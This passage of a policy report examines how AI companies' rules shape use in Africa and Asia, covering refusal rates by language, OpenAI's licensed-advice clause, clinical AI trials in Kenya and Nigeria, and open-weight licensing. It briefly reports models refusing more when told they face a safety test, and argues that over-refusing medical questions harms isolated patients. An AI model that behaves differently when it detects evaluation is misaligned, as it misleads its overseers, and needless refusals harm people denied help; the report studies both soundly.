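None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5.2 comes closest, but OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 family. The IndicSafe models date from 2025 or earlier, and the four in the October study are downloadable models of moderate size. Most of the evidence on newer commercial models comes from their developers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports tests of harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, which included Hindi but no other Indian language and not Swahili. Through the API, without standing instructions, the model avoided helping with 94.67% of harmful requests. In Anthropic's own app, whose instructions include safety guidance, the figure was 99.53%. A Kenyan company building on the model would have to write its own instructions to get a similar benefit,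 although Anthropic also has other safeguards that it left out of these tests.

The model refused 0% of harmless requests through the programming interface and 0.34% in the app. Anthropic combined the seven languages in these results. A combined rate of zero must mean zero in Hindi too, but the combined result for harmful requests could include a lower score in one language. If each language had the same number of prompts and six of them scored 96%, the seventh would have scored only about 87%, given the combined result.

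Refusal rates may also differ less between languages in safety tests than in ordinary use. When Garg and colleagues told models they were taking a safety test, refusals of harmful prompts rose by an average of 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. For Qwen3, the gap between English and Kannada shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. A model that detects a test without being told could show the same effect, though these results do not show that Claude behaved differently in Anthropic's tests.

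Google and OpenAI have published less informative figures on this question. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports multilingual safety only as a change of less than 0.2 percentage points from the previous model, which does not show how safe either model was in any one language. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check content against a written policy, with a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that the exam does not directly assess how well the models classify content.

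Exam scores show that models' command of many languages has improved quickly. An older version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, at 89.8% of its English score in Swahili and 80.3% in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. The current page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 99.2% in Swahili. Better command of Swahili should lead to fewer misread requests, but it would not by itself correct a refusal that depends on English words. Anthropic already publishes exam scores for each language, and if it did the same for refusals, Swahili and Hindi speakers could see whether its rules apply equally to them.

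Defaults other than refusals can vary by language. In July 2026, Anthropic published research on the values Claude expresses in different languages, which the newsletter writer hilaryan (2026) summarised in *One Model, Many Personalities*. Claude tended to be rigorous and challenge users' assumptions in English, but in Indonesian it tended to do what users asked without mentioning its own uncertainty. Refusal rates would not reveal this difference, but it could matter a great deal to someone in Indonesia who asks about a medicine and has no doctor to check the answer.

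## Medical advice where doctors are scarce

From 29 October 2025 until November 2026, OpenAI's usage policy barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A person who asked ChatGPT about a medicine because no doctor was nearby therefore seemed to be breaking the rules, although ChatGPT answered health questions. The current wording no longer covers such patients and applies instead to anyone who builds or offers AI tools that advise others.

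### Three versions of the clause

The October 2025 wording was not much stricter than OpenAI's previous policy for ChatGPT, which had already asked for review by a qualified professional, according to TechYes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*, a repost of a report from The Verge. But many people took the update for a ban. The betting platform Kalshi posted that ChatGPT would no longer give health or legal advice, and later deleted the post. Karan Singhal, who leads health AI at OpenAI, replied that the clause was not new to the terms and that the model's behaviour had not changed (Kanchwala, 2025, *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions*).

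If the models behave the same with or without the clause, it mainly affects who is responsible when advice goes wrong. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) thought OpenAI was shifting responsibility to users. One of them, Oliver Roberts, pointed out OpenAI could even countersue a user for violating its terms. Roberts expected the clause to hurt people who go to court without a lawyer, because they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice anyway. Patients without a doctor are in much the same position.

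The version in force since 20 November 2026 prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI also dropped the words "such as legal or medical advice" and added that customers may not imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials.

| Who | October 2025 wording | November 2026 wording |
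|---|---|---|
| A patient asking about their own illness | Arguably a breach, though the model answers | Not covered, because the patient offers no tool to anyone |
| A clinic whose licensed staff consult a tool | Allowed if their involvement is "appropriate" | Allowed on the same condition |
| A start-up whose app advises patients directly | A breach unless a licensed professional is involved | The same, now in explicit terms, and the app may not pose as a doctor |

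Neither version defines "appropriate involvement" or specifies which country's licence counts. A start-up in Kigali could take the phrase to mean that a doctor writes the app's instructions, checks a sample of its answers or approves every answer before a patient sees it. These options differ greatly in cost. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) considered a service for Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers, each asking one question every working day. They estimated that having experts check the answers would cost over US$13 million a year, even at a tenth of what they had paid their own reviewers. At the prices they recorded, generating the same answers in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, would cost about US$66,000.

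The clause also treats OpenAI's own app differently from its customers' apps. A patient can ask ChatGPT a question with no professional involved, but a start-up that answers the same question with the same model has to involve one. The stricter rule for start-ups has some justification, since patients may mistake a health app for a medical service. But a local developer is also more likely than OpenAI to adapt its answers to its own country's drugs and treatment guidelines. For example, *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes AIFYA, a tool that a Kenyan team built around the national rules for newborn care and tested in two public health facilities. Health workers supervise AIFYA, so a similar tool built on OpenAI's models would probably comply, but a version for mothers to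 use at home probably would not.

### Who counts as a licensed professional

The clause assumes that a patient can reach a licensed professional and that the licence is evidence of competence. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The African figure comes from data that end in 2019. Doctors also tend to work in cities, so rural patients may have much less access than the average suggests.

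Health systems with few doctors give medical work to people with less training. In Kenya, clinical officers deliver most primary care after three years of study and a one-year supervised internship. Nigeria's community health extension workers take a three-year licensed diploma. They are supposed to work under a nurse or doctor, but in rural public clinics they may be the main provider. Both groups could reasonably count as licensed professionals under OpenAI's clause. Rwanda's community health workers typically have limited formal clinical training and follow a fixed national decision tree, according to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, a study protocol. They are the first people many patients see, but it is unclear whether their involvement would satisfy the clause.

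A licence also doesn't guarantee good care. Agweyu and colleagues note that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best-known evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes every decision. Kenya's health ministry, its Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County approved the first large study of the tool, so OpenAI's clause was not the only rule that applied to it.

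That study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them Kenyan, then graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

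The published ratios imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits to licensed clinicians who worked without the tool and 49% of visits to those who had it. The panel's standards were somewhat subjective, since two doctors grading the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error.

The benefit also depended on Penda's managers. During the first month, while Penda was still fixing delays in the software, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed each one how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with colleagues. A clinic that just switched on the tool might see little improvement. The tool also lengthened the median visit from 13 to 16 minutes, which matters in a crowded clinic.

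OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees were co-authors. The study found no clear benefit to patients. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 39% of patients answered the calls.

Agweyu and colleagues ran a randomised trial of an almost identical version of the tool at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, such as death or unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

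After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because failures are so rare in primary care.

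For the trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. The model cost four US cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, so the savings may cover the tool's running costs even if its medical benefit is small.

### Doctors in Kano who saw the same patients

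Both Nairobi studies judged the quality of care from written notes, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write fuller notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health extension workers examined 660 patients, drafted a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patients. Later, the doctor compared the health worker's two plans for each patient without being told which had used the model's feedback.

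The health workers liked the feedback and reported that it improved care in 95% of visits. But the doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced that share by less than one percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia also showed no significant improvement in detection.

University doctors who read only the notes for 59 of the patients found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones. The clinic's doctors saw no significant improvement in the same patients. The university doctors had more training and may have been better judges of long-term risks such as high blood pressure. But they never met the patients, and the graded notes in Nairobi could likewise differ from the care that patients there received.

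The Kano study also raises a problem for OpenAI's clause, which relies on a professional to catch the model's mistakes. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. In the Nairobi trial, experts judged clinicians' decisions to follow or ignore a red warning justified in only 28% of cases. A professional may still prevent some disasters, but neither result suggests that professionals reliably filter out bad advice.

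### Wrong answers to health questions

In Nairobi and Kano, a trained person examined the patient and the model only commented on the notes. A patient alone with a phone depends much more on the model's answer. In studies of such answers, experts usually grade the text, which measures how often the advice is wrong but not how often it harms someone.

*AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* tested ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini on 46 questions about managing diabetes medicines while fasting, in English and Arabic. Of 276 answers, 30 (10.9%) were harmful or contradicted medical guidelines. The rate was 13.8% in Arabic and 8.0% in English, but the study found no statistically significant effect of language. ChatGPT did slightly better in Arabic than in English. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* tested five chatbots on nerve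 pain caused by diabetes, and each gave at least one answer that crossed the study's threshold for possible harm, even in English.

Local clinicians make mistakes too, and Rutunda and colleagues compared them with models. They collected 5,609 questions from 101 Rwandan community health workers and had experts grade answers to about 500 of them on a five-point scale. Every model scored higher than the local doctors and nurses. Google's Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher than the doctors on average. In Kinyarwanda, the models that could produce usable answers scored only 0.15 points lower and still outscored the clinicians.

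The graders seemed to favour the models' long, structured answers over the clinicians' short ones, which often left out important information. A doctor on the phone can supply a missing detail if the health worker asks a follow-up question, but the study allowed only one question and one answer per exchange. It therefore supports using models to advise health workers, but it doesn't show that the models would outperform a doctor in a real conversation.

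### A worked example of the cost of refusing

Whether a model should answer depends on what the patient will do if it refuses. Suppose 1,000 people with the same serious illness ask a chatbot what to do. All the numbers here are illustrative. Wherever the patients live, 10% of the chatbot's answers are harmful, and patients follow the advice they get. After a good answer, 2% of patients still come to serious harm.

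The three groups in the table differ only in the patient's next-best option. That option determines what happens after a refusal and whether anyone can correct a harmful answer before it does lasting damage.

| Next-best option | Seriously harmed if the chatbot refuses | Chance of serious harm after a harmful answer | Seriously harmed if the chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor within an hour | 10 | 10% | 28 |
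| A drug seller | 60 | 25% | 43 |
| Nobody | 100 | 40% | 58 |

Among the 1,000 patients who would otherwise go to a drug seller, 18 of the 900 who get good answers (2%) would come to serious harm, as would 25 of the 100 who get harmful answers, for a total of 43. A refusal would send all 1,000 to the drug seller, and 60 would come to serious harm, 17 more than with answers. Refusing would harm 42 more people than answering if patients had nobody to turn to, and 18 fewer if they had a doctor nearby.

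The same arithmetic gives the share of harmful answers above which refusing is better. If *r* is the risk of serious harm after a refusal, *g* the risk after a good answer and *b* the risk after a harmful one, answering is better as long as that share is below (*r* − *g*) / (*b* − *g*). This threshold is about 17% for patients who can turn to a drug seller and 21% for those who can turn to nobody. For patients near a doctor, refusing is better even if the chatbot never gives a harmful answer, because in this example seeing the doctor carries less risk than relying on a good answer from the chatbot.

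Both wrong answers and refusals do more harm where there is no doctor. Answering would leave 58 people in a remote village seriously harmed, compared with 28 if harmful answers were as easy to correct there as they are near a doctor. The difficulty of correcting them therefore offsets 30 of the 72 cases of serious harm that answering could have prevented.

A patient's isolation can also make refusing the better choice. Suppose the question is about a drug dose for a newborn, and 90% of harmful answers lead to serious harm when nobody can step in. Answering would then harm 108 people, which is worse than refusing. Refusing can also be better when an illness usually clears up by itself, since the patient may do well by waiting, and bad advice could lead them to take a dangerous medicine. So isolation strengthens the case for answering many questions, but not all of them.

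No study has measured all of these risks for real patients. The 10% error rate is close to the 10.9% in the Ramadan study, but the risks that follow an answer or a refusal are guesses. Identifying which group a patient belongs to also requires follow-up questions.

### Caution and its costs

A chatbot's confident answer can keep patients from seeking care they could have reached. A mother who would have travelled four hours to a hospital may stay at home because a chatbot reassured her. She would have counted as having nobody else to turn to, although the hospital was her next-best option. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who was not involved in the Nairobi trial, told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active". Most patients who use a chatbot at home have no oversight.

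But refusing to answer doesn't get the mother to a doctor either. A model can describe the danger signs that justify the journey and simple care for the hours before she arrives, which helps her more than only telling her to consult a doctor. The risk of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to be more cautious than is good for patients. An injured user can show a court the record of a harmful answer, whereas someone who gets sicker after a refusal probably won't blame the company. A developer that tries mainly to avoid lawsuits will therefore refuse too often in the places where refusals do the most harm.

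The argument for answering medical questions is mostly about access. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the trial, thought that AI might help most by giving people timely and consistent access to care, perhaps eventually by dealing with patients itself. An answer costs less than half a US cent, so a model can reach people to whom no health ministry could afford to send a doctor. If those people would otherwise rely on a drug seller, requiring the model to be as safe as a good doctor sets the standard too high.

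However, a model can't examine anyone. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult advised Njeri to check his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard an abnormal sound through a stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The advice worked because someone had measured the boy's heart rate, Njeri knew what to listen for, and a specialist was available. At home, his mother could have told a model only about a fever and a stuffy nose.

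The evidence is stronger for tools that support health workers than for chatbots that replace them, and even for health workers, the evidence for better notes is clearer than the evidence for healthier patients. This doesn't justify refusing everyone who isn't a health worker. When a question is common, delay is dangerous and the advice is simple, such as how to treat a child's dehydration, a model that refuses a patient with no clinic nearby will probably do more harm than one that answers. When asked for a newborn's drug dose, the model should be much less likely to give a number and should focus on getting the family to someone who can examine the child.

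## Open-weight models and the limits of company rules

A health start-up in Kigali that cannot afford to have doctors check its advice could avoid OpenAI's clause on licensed professionals by downloading another developer's open-weight model and running it on its own computers. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. People often call these models open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers "open-weight" more accurate for most of them, since developers rarely publish the training data and code as well.

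People can run an open-weight model themselves or use it through a hosted service. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but someone who opens DeepSeek's free app is using a hosted service, just like a ChatGPT user. DeepSeek can block that person's requests or close the account, but it has no such power over copies that other people run.

### What a developer loses with the download

| Test of de facto regulation | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
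|---|---|---|
| A stated rule | Yes, in the terms and usage policy | Only if the licence restricts uses, and many don't |
| Detection | The developer can check requests and accounts | The developer sees nothing after the download |
| A sanction | Refusals, blocked answers, suspension | Trained refusals, until someone removes them; in theory, a lawsuit |
| Wide reach | Depends on how many people rely on the product | Usually narrow, because people can retrain the model or choose another |
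| No working public alternative | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |

After an open-weight model is downloaded, its licence still applies and it keeps the behaviour it learned in training. A model that refuses to write a protest flyer on its developer's servers will tend to refuse on a laptop in Kampala too, even offline. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further to remove its refusals, and they do not need an account that the developer could close.

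A developer can't monitor or suspend people who run a downloaded copy of its model, and its filters don't apply to that copy unless the developer publishes them separately and the operator installs them. If the developer discovers that the model recommends a dangerous drug dose for newborns, it can correct the hosted version, but a clinic's downloaded copy will keep recommending that dose until the clinic replaces it. But the clinic also benefits, because no company can withdraw its copy or change how it behaves.

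Cloud companies that host other developers' open-weight models can monitor customers and suspend accounts under their own policies. This restores some control over how the models are used, though not to the original developer. When a model runs on a local server, a national authority may be better placed to enforce a rule than the developer, because officials can visit the building.

### Use restrictions in 500 popular models

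*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, as of 11 January 2026. Only 106 of the models (21.2%) came with a usage policy. A further 19.2% were Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has a usage policy on its website but doesn't mention it in the models' documentation or licences. The paper therefore didn't count these models as having a policy. If it had, about 60% of the 500 would still have had none.

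Permissive open-source licences covered 307 of the models (61.4%). Most were Apache 2.0 or MIT, standard licences written for software that let anyone use, modify and redistribute the work with few conditions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, doesn't approve licences that restrict the purposes for which people use a work. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 and publishes a separate list of prohibited uses has therefore set conflicting terms. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence will often prevail, because it grants broad rights and doesn't allow further conditions.

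Users of open-weight models may also never have agreed to the developer's rules. A ChatGPT user has to accept OpenAI's terms, but an open-source licence is a one-sided grant of permission that nobody needs to accept. A separate usage policy binds people only if they agreed to it or at least had proper notice of it, and American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights, since copyright requires a human author. If it doesn't, a developer may have no copyright claim against someone who ignores the licence. Courts have not settled the question, and those in Nigeria or Bangladesh might decide it differently from those in California.

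Even with a perfect licence, a developer would struggle to detect breaches. Downloaded copies don't send usage data back to the developer, and people often retrain a model and publish the result under a new name, sometimes without the original documentation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that developers often cannot enforce licence terms, and treats access to the weights as the more pressing concern.

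Chae and colleagues propose a version of the Apache licence with a usage policy attached. This would remove the conflict between the two but would not help detect misuse, so they also want sites such as Hugging Face to remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. Removal would make new copies harder to find but would not affect existing ones. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) found that several stakeholders from developing countries supported licences that prohibit harmful uses, although it also recorded doubts about enforcement.

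### The terms for Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen

| | Llama 4 | DeepSeek V4 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's own | MIT | Mostly Apache 2.0 |
| Prohibited uses | A usage policy forms part of the licence | None in the licence | A separate policy on Alibaba's website |
| Limits on who may use it | Very large companies need permission; EU developers may not use the multimodal models | None | None in the Apache licence |

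Meta has the strongest legal position of the three. Its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* incorporates the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* and requires users to obey applicable law. A Ugandan team may retrain Llama for a language that the model doesn't officially support if it keeps to the licence and the policy. The policy also requires developers to tell their users about known dangers of their AI system. It asks people to report violations, which is one of the few ways Meta could learn of them.

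Meta also withholds its multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the EU. Europeans may still use other companies' products built on these models. According to The Decoder, Meta attributed the restriction to "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU AI Act. This is nearly the opposite of the Brussels effect, because Meta did not apply European rules everywhere and lets developers in Nairobi use models that it withholds from developers in Paris.

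DeepSeek has loosened its licence terms, which once required every modified version of a model to carry at least the same use restrictions as the original. Willison (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V4* that the company released the preview models of its V4 series in April 2026 under the standard MIT licence. A Bangladeshi company that runs V4 on its own server doesn't have to accept the separate terms of DeepSeek's hosted service, but it still gets whatever political refusals DeepSeek trained into the model.

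### How widely people use Chinese and open-weight models

In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) used website traffic to estimate that American models received about 93% of visits to chatbot websites worldwide in August 2025. Chinese models had passed 10% of visits in 30 countries and 20% in 11, with the largest gains in developing countries and countries close to China.

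Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that Africans used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions. Microsoft, which sells competing services, based this on data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. News reports of the study give different figures for individual countries. Republic World (2026) put DeepSeek's market share at 11–14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, while the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (2026) put it at 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. Either way, other companies had more than 80% of the market in both countries. The market is also fairly small, as only 15.4% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in early 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

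Much of this use probably goes through DeepSeek's free hosted chatbot. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that, in many places, DeepSeek's popularity tracked whether it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. Many of its users may therefore have accepted a phone maker's choice without comparing DeepSeek's rules with OpenAI's.

The evidence for South Asia and Latin America is weaker. In the weeks after its breakthrough release in early 2025, DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in 140 markets, including India and Brazil, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But many people who download an app during a burst of publicity soon stop using it.

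Software developers have moved to Chinese models much faster than the public has. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to about 400 models, processed 172 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) between 5 and 11 October 2026. Chinese models accounted for 86.74 trillion and American models for 18.97 trillion, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The New York Times had put the Chinese share at about half, up from less than a quarter a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026). These shares probably overstate the shift, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around and its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also cover the whole world and measure hosted use.

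These figures exclude models running on local computers. Luong (2026) reported in *Two Loops* that developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. This gives some idea of the scale of local use, but not of where people run the models or how often. Local use is probably a small share of all AI use in Africa, South Asia and Latin America, because few people there have the necessary computers and skills.

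### Who can actually switch

Company rules might seem to govern very little if people can download a free model. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, described Chinese open models in roughly these terms: "Once downloaded, the technology is theirs."

For some businesses, the savings can be decisive. The Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons used a Chinese model to build JibuDocs, which turns paper legal records into searchable databases, for about US$25,000. Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) reports his estimate that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than US$1 million. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, and the comparison is one founder's estimate, but even a much smaller difference could decide whether a start-up survives. Price matters far less to someone who asks a chatbot a few questions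 a day. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but most users never notice because the basic versions are free.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle to running a model locally. The larger DeepSeek V4 model takes up 865 gigabytes and the smaller one 160, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Michael Michie, whose Kenyan start-up EverseTech works on local computing infrastructure, told Xinhua that Kenya has a limited supply of GPUs, the chips that run such models. A model with 14 billion parameters needs about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and developers can compress it to fit on a good desktop computer. But a model that small is much less capable than the best hosted ones, so someone who switches from ChatGPT to a model on their own desktop loses more capability than the gap between the best American and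 Chinese models would suggest.

Michie thought Chinese models performed as well as their competitors and sometimes better, but Fortune (2026) reported in July that they still lagged behind American ones. Many companies use both. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform, uses the Chinese model GLM for coding, data extraction and some customer service, and Western models for more complex or sensitive work, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). The same article pointed out that companies running models themselves come to depend on suppliers of chips and cloud services instead.

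Switching between hosted chatbots is easy, but it only replaces one company's rules with another's. A Kenyan who moves from ChatGPT to DeepSeek's app is no longer bound by OpenAI's usage policy but accepts the terms of a company that must follow Chinese censorship rules. To escape company terms and monitoring altogether, the Kenyan would need to run a permissively licensed model themselves, which takes equipment, technical skill and enough motivation.

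Organisations with engineers can largely avoid company rules by running open-weight models themselves. A bank can do this to keep its customers' data in the country, and a police contractor can do it to avoid a developer's ban on surveillance. Individuals mostly remain subject to company rules because they tend to use whatever is free and already on their phones. The rules therefore constrain patients more than police forces that hire contractors, although the police can do much more harm.

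### Sunflower's answers in Luganda

Even organisations that run their own models may keep defaults they did not choose. Uganda's government and the non-profit Sunbird AI launched Sunflower, a model for Ugandan languages, in October 2025. Sunbird built it on Alibaba's Qwen-3 because Qwen handled those languages best among the Chinese and American models Sunbird tested. *Sunflower* (2025), the paper describing the model, reports the best translation accuracy yet for 24 of 31 languages spoken in Uganda. Farmers use the system for weather forecasts and crop advice.

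The China Media Project, a research group, asked Sunflower political questions in Luganda, three times each. The answers on Taiwan's history were balanced, but Sunflower described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics, avoided criticising the country's human rights record and firmly denied that Xi Jinping was a dictator. Sunbird had adapted the model to translate and give practical advice, and it seems to have kept Qwen's political defaults. According to allAfrica, Sunflower's developers chose a Google model for another project because of such answers.

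One of Sunflower's answers probably did not come from Qwen. Ugandan members of parliament set their own salaries, which are among the highest in the world. Alibaba's models readily acknowledged that this was controversial, but Sunflower attributed the salaries to the members' hard work and the need to attract talent. The China Media Project worried that governments could use local models to control what their citizens read, but it did not show that anyone had trained Sunflower to give this answer. The answer could also be a mistake, since Sunbird designed the model mainly for translation and acknowledges that it sometimes makes things up.

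Sunbird has the weights, so it could train Sunflower to answer differently without asking Alibaba. It would first have to find the answers it wanted to change across more than 30 languages.

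## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No company rule in the six cases clearly passes all five tests of de facto regulation. ChatGPT's stricter defaults for teenagers come closest, and Llama 4's usage policy does worst once someone has downloaded the model. The table scores each rule for a country with no working AI regulator. The Grok case has two rows because X's image limits work very differently from the limits that followed American lawsuits over teenagers.

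| Rule | Stated | Company can detect breaches | Sanction follows | Wide reach | No working public rule | Where it came from | Changes with local law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on live facial recognition | Yes | Partly | Yes, but a weak one | No | Yes, in Indonesia | Very probably foreign law | No |
| X's limits on Grok's images | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Not in Indonesia or Malaysia, which blocked Grok | Company choice, under pressure from regulators | Generation rule yes, editing rule no |
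| ChatGPT's defaults for teenagers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Probably | Usually | Foreign lawsuits | Hardly |
| Refusals to criticise governments | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Varies | Mostly a by-product of training | No |
| Refusals that differ by language | The policy is, the differences aren't | Unevenly | Unevenly | Partly | Varies | A by-product of training | No |
| OpenAI's clause on licensed professionals | Yes, but vaguely | Partly | Seldom, since the model answers anyway | Partly | Not entirely, in Kenya | Company choice | On paper, because licences are national |
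| Llama 4's usage policy, on a downloaded copy | Yes | No | Hardly ever | No | Varies | Company choice | On paper, because it requires users to obey local law |

Several of these scores are judgements. For example, the "probably" for ChatGPT's reach is based on American products' share of the world's chatbot traffic, because no figures show how many teenagers in Ghana or Bangladesh use ChatGPT.

### Rules built into hosted products

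A rule's effect depends heavily on whether the company builds it into its product, as two of OpenAI's rules show. A teenager in Nairobi gets ChatGPT's stricter defaults without reading a policy, and OpenAI doesn't have to catch anyone afterwards. The clause on licensed professionals covers customers who use models on OpenAI's servers, but the model will answer a start-up's patients whether or not the start-up complies. The clause therefore works only if the start-up reads it, decides what "appropriate involvement" means and then obeys.

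Hosting also lets the company fix problems with a rule after release. OpenAI can correct its age estimates if they turn out to be poor, but Meta cannot change copies of Llama 4 that users have already downloaded.

The terms of a usage policy can still influence a customer with a legal department and a lot to lose. A hospital chain that has built its records system on one model will think hard before risking its account, unlike a police contractor with several other suppliers. Such terms therefore tend to restrain cautious customers but not determined ones, which is a serious weakness in a ban on surveillance.

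Most of the rules score poorly on reach because users can switch to another product. But the tests score one company at a time, and switching helps only if the other company has a different rule. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused Reuters' requests for sexualised images, so switching among them wouldn't have helped. If Grok had also refused, four companies acting separately would have come close to a worldwide ban on such images among popular chatbots. The companies don't agree on everything, however, and their terms on surveillance differ.

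### Effects that nobody seems to have chosen

Some of the strongest effects in the table may be unintended. No company has announced that its model will write protest flyers about Donald Trump but not about Xi Jinping, or that it will refuse some harmless sentences in English but none in Swahili. Yet the model applies these patterns automatically, whereas OpenAI can stop a facial recognition project only after someone there notices it.

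The first test excludes unwritten patterns. This distinction is useful because a government that dislikes a written rule can at least quote it to the company and ask for a change. Somebody has to send a model thousands of requests to discover an unwritten pattern, and the next version of the model may behave differently. The exclusion may still seem lenient, since a developer could avoid the label by never writing anything down.

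The studies also leave unclear how much these patterns affect ordinary people. They measured refusals of test requests that researchers designed to be sensitive, but not how often a user in Kampala encounters such a refusal or what the user does next. The effects could be strong for activists and barely noticeable for everyone else.

Local law makes little difference to most of the rules. Only X's rule on generating images follows local law directly. Llama's policy and OpenAI's clause on professionals refer to national law, but these references would have no effect unless somebody at the company knew Ugandan or Rwandan law.

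### Public authorities that used general law

A country without an AI regulator may still have public rules that count under the fifth test. The Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, civil society organisations, investors and academics, treats general laws that apply to AI, such as data protection and copyright, as binding governance in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*. Authorities in Nigeria, Brazil and Kenya have used such laws against technology companies, most often Meta.

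Nigeria's consumer protection regulator fined Meta US$220 million. Quick News Africa's *$200m fine on Meta, WhatsApp, based on discriminatory practices* reports that the regulator based the fine on discriminatory practices, but gives a slightly lower sum. Meta lost its first appeal and by September 2026 was negotiating a settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

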